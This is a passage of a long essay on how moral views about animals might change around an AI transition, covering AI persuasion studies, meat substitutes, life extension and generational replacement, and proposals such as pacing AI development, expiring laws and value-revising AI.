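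Changing one's diet is harder than signing a petition, however. *16 Minutes of Dominion Changed What People Chose to Eat* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, describes an experiment by Lisa Kramer and Peter Landry that used a documentary instead of AI. Students watched 16 minutes of footage, mostly of pigs on industrial farms. Their demand for meals containing meat immediately fell by 27%, but a week later it was only 13.5% below its original level.

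### Persuasion for either side

AI persuasion gives no inherent advantage to people who want moral change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with 3,996 Americans, arguing for or against a conspiracy theory each person was unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories.

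That safeguard would be less effective on moral questions, because each side can make its case with true statements. A defender of livestock farming can cite jobs, nutrition and rural traditions, and an opponent can cite cages and slaughter.

If both sides use equally persuasive AI on the same people, most of the effect may cancel out. Suppose one side's AI talks to 60% of adults and the other's to 40%, and each conversation shifts a person's opinion by a lasting 1.9 points toward that side. Average opinion would move about 0.4 points toward the first side (20% of 1.9).

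The outcome would then depend on which side reaches more people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their study of expert persuaders that large companies, political campaigns and governments could gain most because they can afford the best systems. Those systems' developers could also gain, by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer opponents. The campaign for same-sex marriage won against opponents with far more money, so spending alone does not decide such contests.

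*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views when the AI argued against those views, but no more confident when it argued for them. If the same is true of moral views, heavy use of AI by both sides could leave everyone less certain. That would weaken the present consensus on eating meat, but also any new consensus that replaced it.

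### Would AI make farmed animals obsolete?

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly work on AI, expect animal farming to lose its economic purpose. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), they say they think some technology, perhaps one nobody has yet imagined, will outcompete farmed animals, just as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They spent only two or three days on the review and call its conclusions tentative.

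*The future will be weirder than that* is much more confident. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence changes almost everything. Machines that could copy themselves would make it trivial to grow meat more cheaply than any farm could, and this would be among the smaller changes. The paper considers it a mistake to expect today's farm lobby to block this meat, arguing that nobody has explained why the politics of 2026 would still have any influence.

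This is a strong argument that advanced AI could replace farmed animals, but not that people would want it to. A farmer who bought a tractor wanted a ploughed field and did not care what pulled the plough. Some people who buy meat do care that it came from an animal, so even a perfect copy would lack something they want.

A small number of such people could keep many farms open. People slaughtered about 72 billion land animals for food in 2018, so a 95% fall in demand would still leave about 3.6 billion slaughtered a year. Vaintrob and West accept that nostalgia could keep some farming going. But meat from real animals might become a luxury, and customers who pay luxury prices can insist on better treatment of the animals.

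In a comment on the review, Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animal welfare, argued that people may still want cheap, convenient food from familiar brands however strange the future becomes. West replied that a McDonald's able to run without human workers would soon find something more profitable than keeping hens in cages, and that the new method might be even crueller. So a farming practice could become obsolete without animals being any better off.

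Attachment to wild nature may last longer than attachment to meat. Vaintrob and West think that most animals in a world transformed by AI would exist because people feel sentimental about them, so wild animals would probably account for most animal suffering. A better product can replace pigs as food, but not a wilderness that people value for being wild. Technology would also make the moral question of whether to prevent hunger and disease in wild animals more pressing, because it might make intervention possible for the first time.

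### What people order when there is a substitute

Existing substitutes give some idea of how attached people are to ordinary meat. Malan, Bartolotto and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Selection of Low-Carbon-Footprint Entrées*, studied a university dining hall that began serving plant-based mince from Impossible Foods. One menu offered burritos with the mince, steak or vegetables, and a build-your-own counter offered the mince alongside minced beef every day. Students had paid for the whole term in advance, so price could not influence their choice.

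The researchers compared sales in autumn 2018 and autumn 2019 with those at other dining halls on the campus. The new dishes made up more than 11% of main courses sold at the hall that introduced them. But they reduced beef's share of sales by only an estimated 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the adjustments for sales elsewhere. Students also bought fewer of the other vegetarian dishes (Food Politics, 2022), so the mince partly replaced meatless meals. The university ran a campaign for low-carbon food at the same time, which may also have contributed to the fall in beef's share.

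Other evidence supports this. *New alternatives, same orders*, a paper from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, examined 19 restaurants that introduced plant-based products between 2016 and 2023. It found essentially no evidence that customers bought less meat, even when it tracked the same customers over time.

*Research report: Adding a plant-based option (or two) doesn't change behavior* describes an experiment in which people chose a taco filling from one of three menus, with about 1,500 people for each menu:

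| Menu | Chose meat | Chose the vegetable filling | Chose a new plant-based filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new filling | 89.1% | 9.2% | |
| One new filling | 88.8% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Two new fillings | 87.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The new fillings took more customers from the vegetable filling than from meat. The share choosing meat fell by 1.5 percentage points, a drop small enough to be chance.

These results count against the idea that a good substitute will end animal farming by itself, but they don't refute the argument that farming animals could become obsolete. Students may not have thought the mince tasted as good as beef, and AI might produce a substitute they couldn't tell from the real thing. Ordinary meat also stayed on the menu at its usual price in each case. Farmers stopped using oxen because keeping them became a waste of money, and no dining hall has tested what students would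 do if beef cost ten times as much as the alternative. But AI could just as easily make beef cheaper, so the substitute might never have a large price advantage.

### Do moral views follow practice?

If people stopped farming animals for practical reasons, their moral views might change too, because those views may exist partly to justify what people already do. Many people eat animals but dislike the thought of harming them. They can relieve this tension by changing their diet or by deciding that animals' minds are too simple for the harm to matter much. On this account, people play down animals' minds because they eat them, and should do so less once they stop eating them.

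Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, express this idea in a simple model:

moral cost of eating meat = sensitivity to guilt × believed harm × amount of meat eaten

Suppose two people each have a sensitivity of 1, but one eats ten portions of meat a week and the other eats two. Both learn something that would raise their estimate of the harm per portion from 2 to 3. Accepting it would raise the moral cost from 20 to 30 for the first person and from 4 to 6 for the second, so the first has five times as much to gain by rejecting it. If a good substitute led the first person to eat less meat, they would have less reason to reject the information.

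Buttlar, Rothe and colleagues (2020) write in *Food for Thought* that information about the harms of meat often fails to change people's diets because they resolve the conflict by disengaging morally instead. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, a review, found that people feel more empathy and become more willing to eat less meat when researchers show them living animals or use the word "pig" instead of "pork". This suggests that eating meat is easier when people don't think about the animal. It is only indirect evidence for the stronger claim that eating animals causes people to deny that animals have minds, and most of these effects are self-reported.

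According to the model, learning about a new substitute should make people more willing to object to farming. Freitas-Groff and colleagues tested this prediction on 6,000 Americans. Each person read about a meatball made from conventional meat, plants or cultured meat (grown from animal cells), and almost all then watched a video of conditions on a large pig farm.

Reading about cultured meat had the opposite effect, lowering people's agreement that vegetarian food is morally preferable to factory-farmed meat by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their donations to an animal charity did not clearly change. Reading about the plant-based meatball had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Two further experiments with 5,175 people gave broadly similar results.

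A likely explanation is backlash. Nearly 40% of those who read about cultured meat were "not interested at all" in it, and some may have seen it as a threat to the food they liked. Another possibility, raised by the Sentience Institute in its own research on animal-free food, is that people see less need to restrict farming if they expect technology to solve the problem anyway.

The results fit the model better when the researchers changed how much people liked the product. Half of the cultured-meat group read comments calling the meat "disgusting" and "unnatural". They liked it less and believed slightly less strongly that farming harms animals. But they were not clearly less likely to think vegetarian food morally preferable, so the support for the model is limited. Freitas-Groff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which French students made fewer arguments in favour of meat after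 learning about a substitute for foie gras. However, foie gras is a luxury and much easier to give up than meatballs.

None of these experiments can show what would happen if people had lived without farmed meat for twenty years. Historical cases cover longer periods but have no control groups. Freitas-Groff and colleagues note that Western attitudes to child labour changed as machines spread, and that cars and fossil fuels ended practices involving horses and whales that some people now find repugnant. Campaigners were also active in some of these cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in views came from the technology.

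People do not necessarily come to condemn a practice once they no longer need it. Fur is a recent example. Hardly any American needs fur to keep warm, yet most still find wearing it acceptable.

### When a practice ends and the view behind it stays

People who stop eating animals but still see them as resources may find new uses for them, as happened with whales. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, but manufacturers later learned to make margarine from whale oil, and whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than they had when lamps burned whale oil. Governments agreed to stop commercial whaling only in the 1980s, after stocks had collapsed and public opinion had turned against whaling.

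Vaintrob and West give two examples of new ways advanced technology might use animals: engineering them as living bioreactors to produce a valuable protein, and building drones that are part animal and part machine. People might not recognise such creatures as animals, so concern for pigs and chickens might not extend to them. Customers would also be unlikely to see them, whereas anyone who eats chicken knows it came from an animal.

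Obsolescence could still make moral change easier. Once almost nobody earns a living from livestock, voters would lose very little from a ban on factory farming, and a broadly worded law could also cover new uses. If people deny that animals have minds mainly because they eat them, children who had never eaten an animal would have no reason to deny it. But those children would take about 60 years to replace the adults who had eaten animals, and a new industry could establish itself long before then.

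## Would much longer human lives slow moral change?

If people lived for centuries, most of today's adults would still be voting long after a generation raised without meat had grown up. For this reason, several writers have argued that radical life extension would slow or even stop moral change.

Gyngell (2015), in *The ethics of human life extension*, argues that much longer lives could make humanity less able to adapt, both culturally and biologically, and that this "may impede moral progress". Gyngell and a co-author explain why in an article for The Conversation. Longer lives would increase the population unless people had fewer children, but then generations would turn over far more slowly. People tend to look for evidence for what they already believe, so those whose moral views formed more than a century ago would probably still hold them, and some would still be in power. Past societies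 endorsed slavery and outlawed homosexuality. Ours is probably making serious mistakes too, and slower turnover could delay their recognition.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a similar case in a debate with the journalist Ronald Bailey, *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (2003). Fukuyama called life extension a negative externality, meaning that it benefits the person who lives longer but harms everyone else. He argued that people form a world view early and rarely give it up, so societies adapt when one generation succeeds another. He did not want to ban or regulate the research. In Walker's later interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he went further and said, "If you didn't have generational turnover, you'd never have social change."

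That is too strong, since a large part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from adults who changed their minds. But a weaker version of the argument could still be right. It combines four claims:

- People's moral views settle early in life.
- Old people keep their power for as long as they live.
- People who live longer have fewer children.
- New generations hold better moral views than the ones they replace.

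The claim that the young usually have better values matters only to whether slower moral change would be bad. Someone who thinks the young usually have worse values could agree that long lives slow moral change and welcome the slowdown.

### The 60-year model without deaths

In the basic model of generational replacement, adults belong to 60 equal cohorts and everyone dies at 78. If everyone who becomes an adult from year 0 onwards holds a new view and no one older does, half of adults hold it after 30 years and 90% after 54.

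Now suppose that deaths stop in year 0 and births continue as before. After *t* years, the 60 original cohorts are all still alive and *t* new ones have joined them, so the share who hold the new view is:

*t* / (60 + *t*)

The new cohorts' share of adults reaches half after 60 years and 90% after 540 years, when there are 540 new cohorts and still 60 old ones. It never reaches 100%. By year 540, there would also be ten times as many adults as at the start.

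A society might avoid such growth by having fewer children. If only a tenth as many people turn 18 each year, the share becomes 0.1*t* / (60 + 0.1*t*), and the new view takes 600 years to reach half. The table compares these cases with more modest extensions of life, in which births stay the same:

| Scenario | Half of adults hold the new view | 90% hold it | All hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at 78 | 30 years | 54 years | 60 years |
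| Everyone dies at 88 | 35 years | 63 years | 70 years |
| Everyone dies at 138 | 60 years | 108 years | 120 years |
| Nobody dies | 60 years | 540 years | Never |
| Nobody dies, a tenth as many new adults | 600 years | 5,400 years | Never |

Ten extra years of life would not slow moral change much, because they would delay the halfway point by only five years. Retro Biosciences, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested $180 million, aims to add ten years.

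Even an end to all deaths would barely slow moral change at first. If approval differs by 18 points between new cohorts and old ones, average opinion shifts by about 0.9 points in three years whether or not anyone dies. After ten years the shift is 3.0 points with deaths and 2.6 without, and after thirty years it is 9 with deaths and 6 without. Almost all of the early change comes from new adults arriving, because the old people who die in those years hold the same views as the old people who remain, so their deaths barely alter the average.

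A fall in births slows replacement far more, but only after 18 years, because children already born will keep turning 18 until then. Counting all of those children shortens the time until half of adults hold the new view from 600 years to about 440.

It is uncertain how far births would fall. Bailey cited the demographer Jay Olshansky's calculation that if everyone became immortal at once, and birth rates followed the trends projected at the time, the world would have about 13 billion people in 2100. That increase is large, but it would not force people to stop having children this century. Kuruc and Manley's *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* likewise treats slower ageing as giving more and better years to the same number of people.

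People might choose to have fewer children anyway. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* cites Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson's worry that children could become an afterthought for people who no longer age. It also cites Steve Fuller's suggestion that someone with eternity to pursue their aspirations has less reason to pass them on.

Governments might also limit births. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that the philosopher John Harris has suggested this could be better than limiting lifespans. It also describes a survey in which 69% of 198 British people preferred a population of 2 million living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference for longer lives over more people began to reverse once lifespans reached 150. The survey was small, and people's choices between imaginary populations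 are a poor guide to how many children they would have.

### A steady trend would lag further behind

The table describes a single break, in which every cohort after a certain date holds the new view. Longer lives have a different effect when each cohort moves a little further than the one before.

Suppose approval of something is 0.5 points higher in each successive birth year, and nobody changes their mind. Average approval then depends only on the average birth year. If everyone dies at 78, the average adult is 48, so the average birth year is 1982 in 2030 and 1983 in 2031. It advances by one year every year, so average approval rises by 0.5 points a year.

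If everyone instead lives to 138, and has done so for long enough that the age structure is stable, the average adult is 78. The average birth year still advances by one year every year, and approval still rises by 0.5 points. Each year's new adults are a smaller share of the population, but they differ more from the people they replace:

- Death at 78: 1/60 of adults × a 30-point gap = 0.5 points a year
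- Death at 138: 1/120 of adults × a 60-point gap = 0.5 points a year

The downside of much longer lives is that average opinion would be 30 points behind that of the newest adults, compared with 15 points when people die at 78.

Opinion would also move more slowly while lives were getting longer. If lifespans jumped from 78 to 138, nobody would die of old age for 60 years. The average age of adults would rise by 30 years over that period, so their average birth year would advance by only 30 years instead of 60, and approval would rise at half its usual speed. If nobody ever died and births stayed constant, the trend would stay at half speed.

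This makes moderate life extension less threatening than the 540-year figure suggests. But it assumes the trend continues, and approval can't rise above 100%. At 0.5 points per birth year, a view goes from no support to universal support across 200 birth years. If people lived for a thousand years, the newest cohorts would reach full agreement long before the oldest opponents died, and the rest of the change would come only as those opponents died. If AI made lives much longer and also made present institutions hard to change, opinion would be moving at half speed in the decades when it could still affect the outcome.

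### Would views stay settled for a century?

All these calculations assume that nobody changes their mind, which is false. Many Americans came to support same-sex marriage in their late fifties or later, and Danigelis and colleagues found that older cohorts' views on many subjects changed over three decades.

Longer lives would also give slow changes more time to add up, so a view that looks settled over four years may not stay settled over 150. If the drift that Lersch found continued in one direction for a century, it would amount to about 35 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. That extrapolates far beyond the data, and drifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

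Another reply is that old people resist new ideas because their brains are ageing, which life-extension technology would prevent. A commenter on Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Against immortality?* points out that memory, creativity and concentration decline with age. If a treatment restored them, old people might be as open to new ideas as anyone else. Gyngell and his co-author answer that even people with sharp minds favour evidence for what they already believe.

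The survey evidence gives some support to both sides. If the settled dispositions model is right, views settle decades before most people's minds decline, so restoring youthful brains would not make those views easier to change. But Kiley and Vaisey found no consistent difference by age on most of the questions that showed lasting change. If 70-year-olds revise their views about as often as 40-year-olds do, we have no obvious reason to expect healthy 150-year-olds to be much more rigid. No survey can test this directly, because nobody has ever had a young brain and 150 years of memories.

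Fukuyama's own example is also hard to interpret. He said in 2003 that only people over 65 still voted Communist in the former Soviet Union. Those voters may have kept the outlook of their youth, as he assumed, or chosen the party they expected to protect their pensions.

### Must the powerful die before others can replace them?

Fukuyama cites Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco as leaders who stayed in power long after their political lives should have ended. Elon Musk thinks scientists will probably find ways to extend life, but he similarly worries about "things getting locked in place", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Living Forever Is 'Highly Likely'*.

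Bailey replied that competition and elections already remove people who have stayed too long. Bill Gates started his own company instead of working his way up at IBM, and Bill Clinton became president in his forties. *Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example* similarly argues that young people blocked by ageing chief executives can open a competing firm.

This works better for business than for morals. A new firm needs only enough customers to survive, whereas people with a minority moral view must win over a majority to change the law. If most voters are 150 years old, regular elections will keep producing governments that suit them.

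The best evidence on what happens when powerful people die comes from science. The physicist Max Planck held that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared these researchers' narrow fields with similar fields whose eminent researcher was still alive.

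After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. That increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the most-cited 1%, and the number of papers in the least-cited quarter did not clearly change.

The people who moved in were mostly established scientists from other fields. Only about 1% of papers in the stars' fields came from researchers publishing for the first time. The stars had rarely controlled who could enter. Only three of the 452 had sat on government grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Their output rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star, but by about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a less cited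 one.

These results support the claim that eminent people hold back change simply by being there, but give little support to the claim that old people can't accept new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies rarely found established scientists slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The newcomers in their own study changed the direction of the fields without radically disrupting earlier work.

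These findings may carry over to morals only in part. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them even to other sciences, where people collaborate differently. A scientific revolution also brings evidence that is hard to ignore, and moral arguments seldom do. Most importantly, nobody has to displace an incumbent to decide that eating meat is wrong. Each adult's opinion counts once in a poll, and no single death would free millions of people to reconsider. The closest parallel is with churches, political parties and campaign groups, where one dominant figure might discourage others from proposing a new direction.

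In such organisations, a leader's retirement or a term limit might work as well as a death, if outsiders of any age can bring new ideas once a star has gone. Azoulay and colleagues studied only deaths, however. In the discussion of *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt likes the idea of limiting how long people can hold certain jobs but doubts that society would adopt it.

Term limits also would not change who votes. If nobody died and only a tenth as many people came of age each year as now, new cohorts would make up 9% of adults after 60 years. Forcing every president out after eight years would then usually replace one member of the old cohorts with another.

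Many dictators leave office only when they die. Work by the philosopher Anders Sandberg suggests that longer lifespans would have prolonged past dictatorships only slightly on average, because most ended for other reasons. Cotton-Barratt finds this only somewhat reassuring, since the danger comes from exceptional cases. He imagines that 2% of dictators could hold a country for a thousand years or more. If 50 dictators had the chance, there would then be a 64% probability that at least one succeeded. The 2% is purely illustrative, but historical averages can't rule it out.

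### Death as a way to improve moral views

Even if long lives did slow moral change, letting people die would be a very harmful remedy. In the example with an 18-point gap, deaths move opinion by only 3 points in 30 years. At the 2025 rate, about 93 million Americans would die in that time, or 31 million for each point. Deaths contribute more when every cohort differs from the last. With a trend of 0.5 points per birth year, they account for half of the movement, but that is still about 12 million deaths for each point.

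Han and de Magalhães argue in *The ethics case for longevity science* (2026) that no common objection, including stagnation, is a decisive reason to hold back research on ageing. On overpopulation, they say that withholding treatment to keep the population down would use living people as a means to an abstract goal. The same argument could apply to letting people die for the sake of moral progress.

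Death is also an unreliable way to improve a society's moral views, because it removes good views along with bad ones. People who have lived through a war or a dictatorship may understand dangers that later generations know only from books. New cohorts are not always more sympathetic to the causes their elders took up. Examples include young Americans' views on fur and their recent views on same-sex marriage.

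These replies are weaker if present morals permit harm on a vast scale. People slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, so if longer lives kept factory farming going for an extra decade, more than 700 billion more animals would be slaughtered. Someone who gives their suffering great weight might accept many human deaths to end it sooner. But they would also have to show that those deaths would end factory farming a decade sooner, and in these calculations deaths change opinion slowly.

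Cotton-Barratt imagines a button that would have made everyone immortal 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. He leans towards not pressing it, partly because a conqueror might then have ruled the world for ever. Yet he would gladly raise today's life expectancy by 10% or 50%, and becomes much more hesitant only at a hundredfold increase. A commenter replies that listing the problems of immortality is not enough, because people would try to solve them. The commenter thinks research will probably add a year of life now and then, so society can watch the effects of each gain before the next.

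Han and de Magalhães also expect gradual progress that gives institutions time to adapt. But slower moral change would be hard to notice. In the example above, stopping all deaths would reduce the shift in opinion from replacement by only 0.4 points over ten years, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A society could therefore wait decades for clear evidence of stagnation.

### If AI extends lives

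AI might bring radical life extension much sooner than medical research would without it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists the first immortal beings among the mechanisms that could fix values in place, and describes death as a "natural brake" on how long any set of values can last. He thinks AGI could lead to very rapid technological progress, including treatments that slow or end biological ageing. Digital minds would not age at all. He imagines a case in which Stalin could upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate it closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

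Han and de Magalhães think it highly unlikely that a single breakthrough will end ageing, because human biology is complex and trials are slow. AI may help more with the biology than with the trials, since finding out whether a treatment adds 30 years to people's lives may take a long time.

If life extension depends on advanced AI, it will arrive too late to slow moral change before an AI transition, but it would affect moral change afterwards. If nobody died and births stayed constant, people who were adults at the transition would still be half of all adults 60 years later. Without life extension, almost all of them would have died by then. Moral change after the transition would therefore depend much more on persuading them.

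New digital minds could change these proportions very quickly, because their numbers would not depend on human births. Whether they brought fresh moral views to a society would depend on how people made them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new beings who learn from scratch, without people "putting too heavy a thumb on the scales".

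## What could keep later moral change possible?

If an AI transition is likely to come before moral views have finished changing, people could try to delay it, keep the decisions made during it reversible, build AI that revises its values, or change farming sooner. Several of these proposals come from people who mainly worry about losing control of AI, so any benefit to later moral change would be a side effect.

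### Buying time

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves AI would delay many decisive moments at once, giving people and institutions longer to react. He is pessimistic about a slowdown because each country would fear that its rival might carry on, and because laws to slow progress would be hard to enforce when that progress comes from better software. But he sees some hope because leaders in both the United States and China would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since the upheaval could drive them from power. Each side would also find it hard to hide a sudden acceleration from the other's spies.

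A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. But MacAskill warns that such a country might gain enough power to make an autocratic future more likely. Relying on a large lead to gain time could therefore cause the lock-in that the extra time was supposed to prevent.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Companies are in much the same position as countries because no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

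Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make AI safer. The extra time would also allow more public deliberation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation to put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

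One of these speed limits is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could hold. Both countries would keep adding computers during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a country that cheated could progress. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. A country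 that begins six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

A country that has less time to respond to cheating must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, a little over half of Plan A's five years. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making at all. Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, so the exact months mean little. An agreement that also limited new chips, which MacAskill suggests, should last longer because growth in computing power is what shortens the response time.

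The table shows how far moral opinion might move during delays of various lengths. It uses the same rates as before, and the figures for generational replacement assume an 18-point gap between generations.

| Delay | Adults who are new | Replacement alone | At the pace of animal testing | At the pace of same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.06% | 0.01 points | 0.03 points | 0.07 points |
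| 90 days | 0.4% | 0.07 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 years | 3.3% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 31.8 months | 4.4% | 0.8 points | 2.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 years | 8.3% | 1.5 points | 4 points | 8.5 points |
| 30 years | 50% | 9 points | 24 points | 51 points |

Waiting periods could add up, because each new model would trigger another. Ten 90-day waits would take about two and a half years if none overlapped with other delays, which is still far too short for generational replacement to change views much. Plan A as a whole would allow more time, because AI would not pass the level of top human experts until at least 2040. By then, younger generations would have replaced about 22% of today's adults, and opinion could move by 22 points if it changed as fast as it did on same-sex marriage.

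However, two years is long enough to negotiate a treaty or pass a law, so a short delay may be most useful for making sure that later generations can reverse what this one decides.

### Laws and treaties that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI made society change much faster, the period could instead end after computers had done a set amount of computation.

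Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill also cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson took the number from mortality tables, which implied that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. In the 60-year model of replacement, the equivalent today is 30 years. If nobody died, that point would never come, so a society with radical life extension would need another basis for choosing an expiry date.

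Putting an expiry date on a policy, such as a subsidy for livestock farming, means that its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing a majority to repeal it. Vaintrob and West give the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which has instructions to buy surplus farm products. Such purchases could keep livestock farms in business even if nobody wanted the meat.

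The main objection is that good laws would expire too. A ban on cages would need renewing as often as a subsidy for them, and it could lapse if public opinion turned against it for a few years around a renewal date. An expiry date also offers little protection if the people in power can ignore it, and a government with a loyal AI police force could cancel the renewal vote.

Treaties that limit AI itself also face the problem of when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents. But AI companies that expected the limits to end could spend the final years preparing to speed up, and everyone with a stake in renewal would know when to lobby. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would instead last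 until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. That avoids a rush at the end, but governments might never agree that the danger had passed.

Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The limits would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

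### Who would represent animals in a period of reflection?

Some decisions cannot expire because nobody could undo them. One proposal, sometimes called a "long reflection", is for humanity to postpone such decisions while it works out what it values. MacAskill suggests, for example, delaying large-scale claims to resources in space, because whoever takes them first might keep them indefinitely. Countries could agree now to restrictions that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Among decisions that affect animals, Vaintrob and West mention choices about spreading wildlife to other planets.

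A period of reflection would protect animals only if someone with influence spoke for them. One option is a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and have time to hear evidence. Of 100 Americans picked at random, about four would already think eating meat is morally wrong. Many more would object to cruel treatment, and some might change their minds during the hearings, but animals would still depend on people who eat them to speak for them.

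Another option is to appoint guardians for animals, as courts do for young children. Animals could never complain about a bad guardian, as children can once they grow up, so much would depend on who chose the guardians. Those chosen might not share the public's view of animals. Employees of American wildlife agencies, for example, are far less likely than the public to see animals as companions. AI systems acting as advocates might know more about what animals need, but their developers would have to decide how much weight to give those needs.

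A period of reflection also favors existing practices, because they continue while people think. At the 2018 rate, people would slaughter more than 1.4 trillion land animals during 20 years of reflection. Waiting is easier to justify for practices that have not begun, such as livestock farming on other planets.

### Building moral change into AI

Developers could give AI a way of improving its values instead of a fixed set of them. MacAskill thinks this would be easier to get right. An AI with a slightly flawed way of reasoning about ethics might correct itself, while one with slightly flawed values would be more likely to preserve them. But he doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want AI to make predictable judgements, stay close to the status quo and avoid controversy.

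ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to let researchers train and test AI on moral change. The team used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to produce 18 language models, each reflecting the writing of one century. In three kinds of test, other AI systems then had to keep up with human values as these changed from century to century, predict the next change, and cope with the influence their own answers can have on the people they learn from.

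The simplest methods keep updating an AI on each new century's values. Others project the trend forward, so that an AI trained on data up to the eighteenth century would try to predict the values of the nineteenth. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and others later studied the third problem in chatbots that people use. ProgressGym's historical models can reflect only what people wrote down and others preserved, which for most of those centuries left out nearly all of the poor and most women.

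A more basic objection is that a projected trend does not justify the moral views it predicts. Forecasts can be wrong. An AI that extrapolated in 2022 from the trend in American support for same-sex marriage would have missed the decline that followed. Even a correct forecast would not settle the moral question. Proof that nearly everyone in 2100 will approve of keeping pigs in cages would be no reason to think the practice is acceptable.

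Someone also has to decide which trend to project. Americans have become less accepting of animal testing, while the number of animals on farms worldwide is growing. An AI that projects only the first trend relies on a moral judgement its designers have already made. Projections could still serve as warnings. If an AI predicts that later generations will probably condemn a practice, a government might hesitate before making it permanent.

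In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that the extrapolation should include all sentient beings, because the reasons for counting every human, and not just the AI's designers, also apply to animals that can suffer.

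It is hard to say what a hen would want if she knew more, because a hen that could think about ethics would be so different that we might learn little about real hens from her wishes. An AI could avoid this problem by counting only the interests hens already have, such as avoiding pain and moving freely. Another reply is that animals don't need to be included separately, because people would care about them once they were better informed. That may be true, but if it isn't, animals are left with no protection.

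Vaintrob and West are cautious about giving AI specific views on animals, such as rules for how to treat hens. Developers may train future models so differently that these views do not carry over, and companies may remove values that annoy customers, such as those that make a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. Views that did last could also do harm. If animal farming were about to disappear for economic reasons, an AI with firm ideas about good farming might keep it going in a kinder form. Vaintrob and West are more positive about giving AI general values, such as concern for anything that can suffer.

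### What animal advocates could do now

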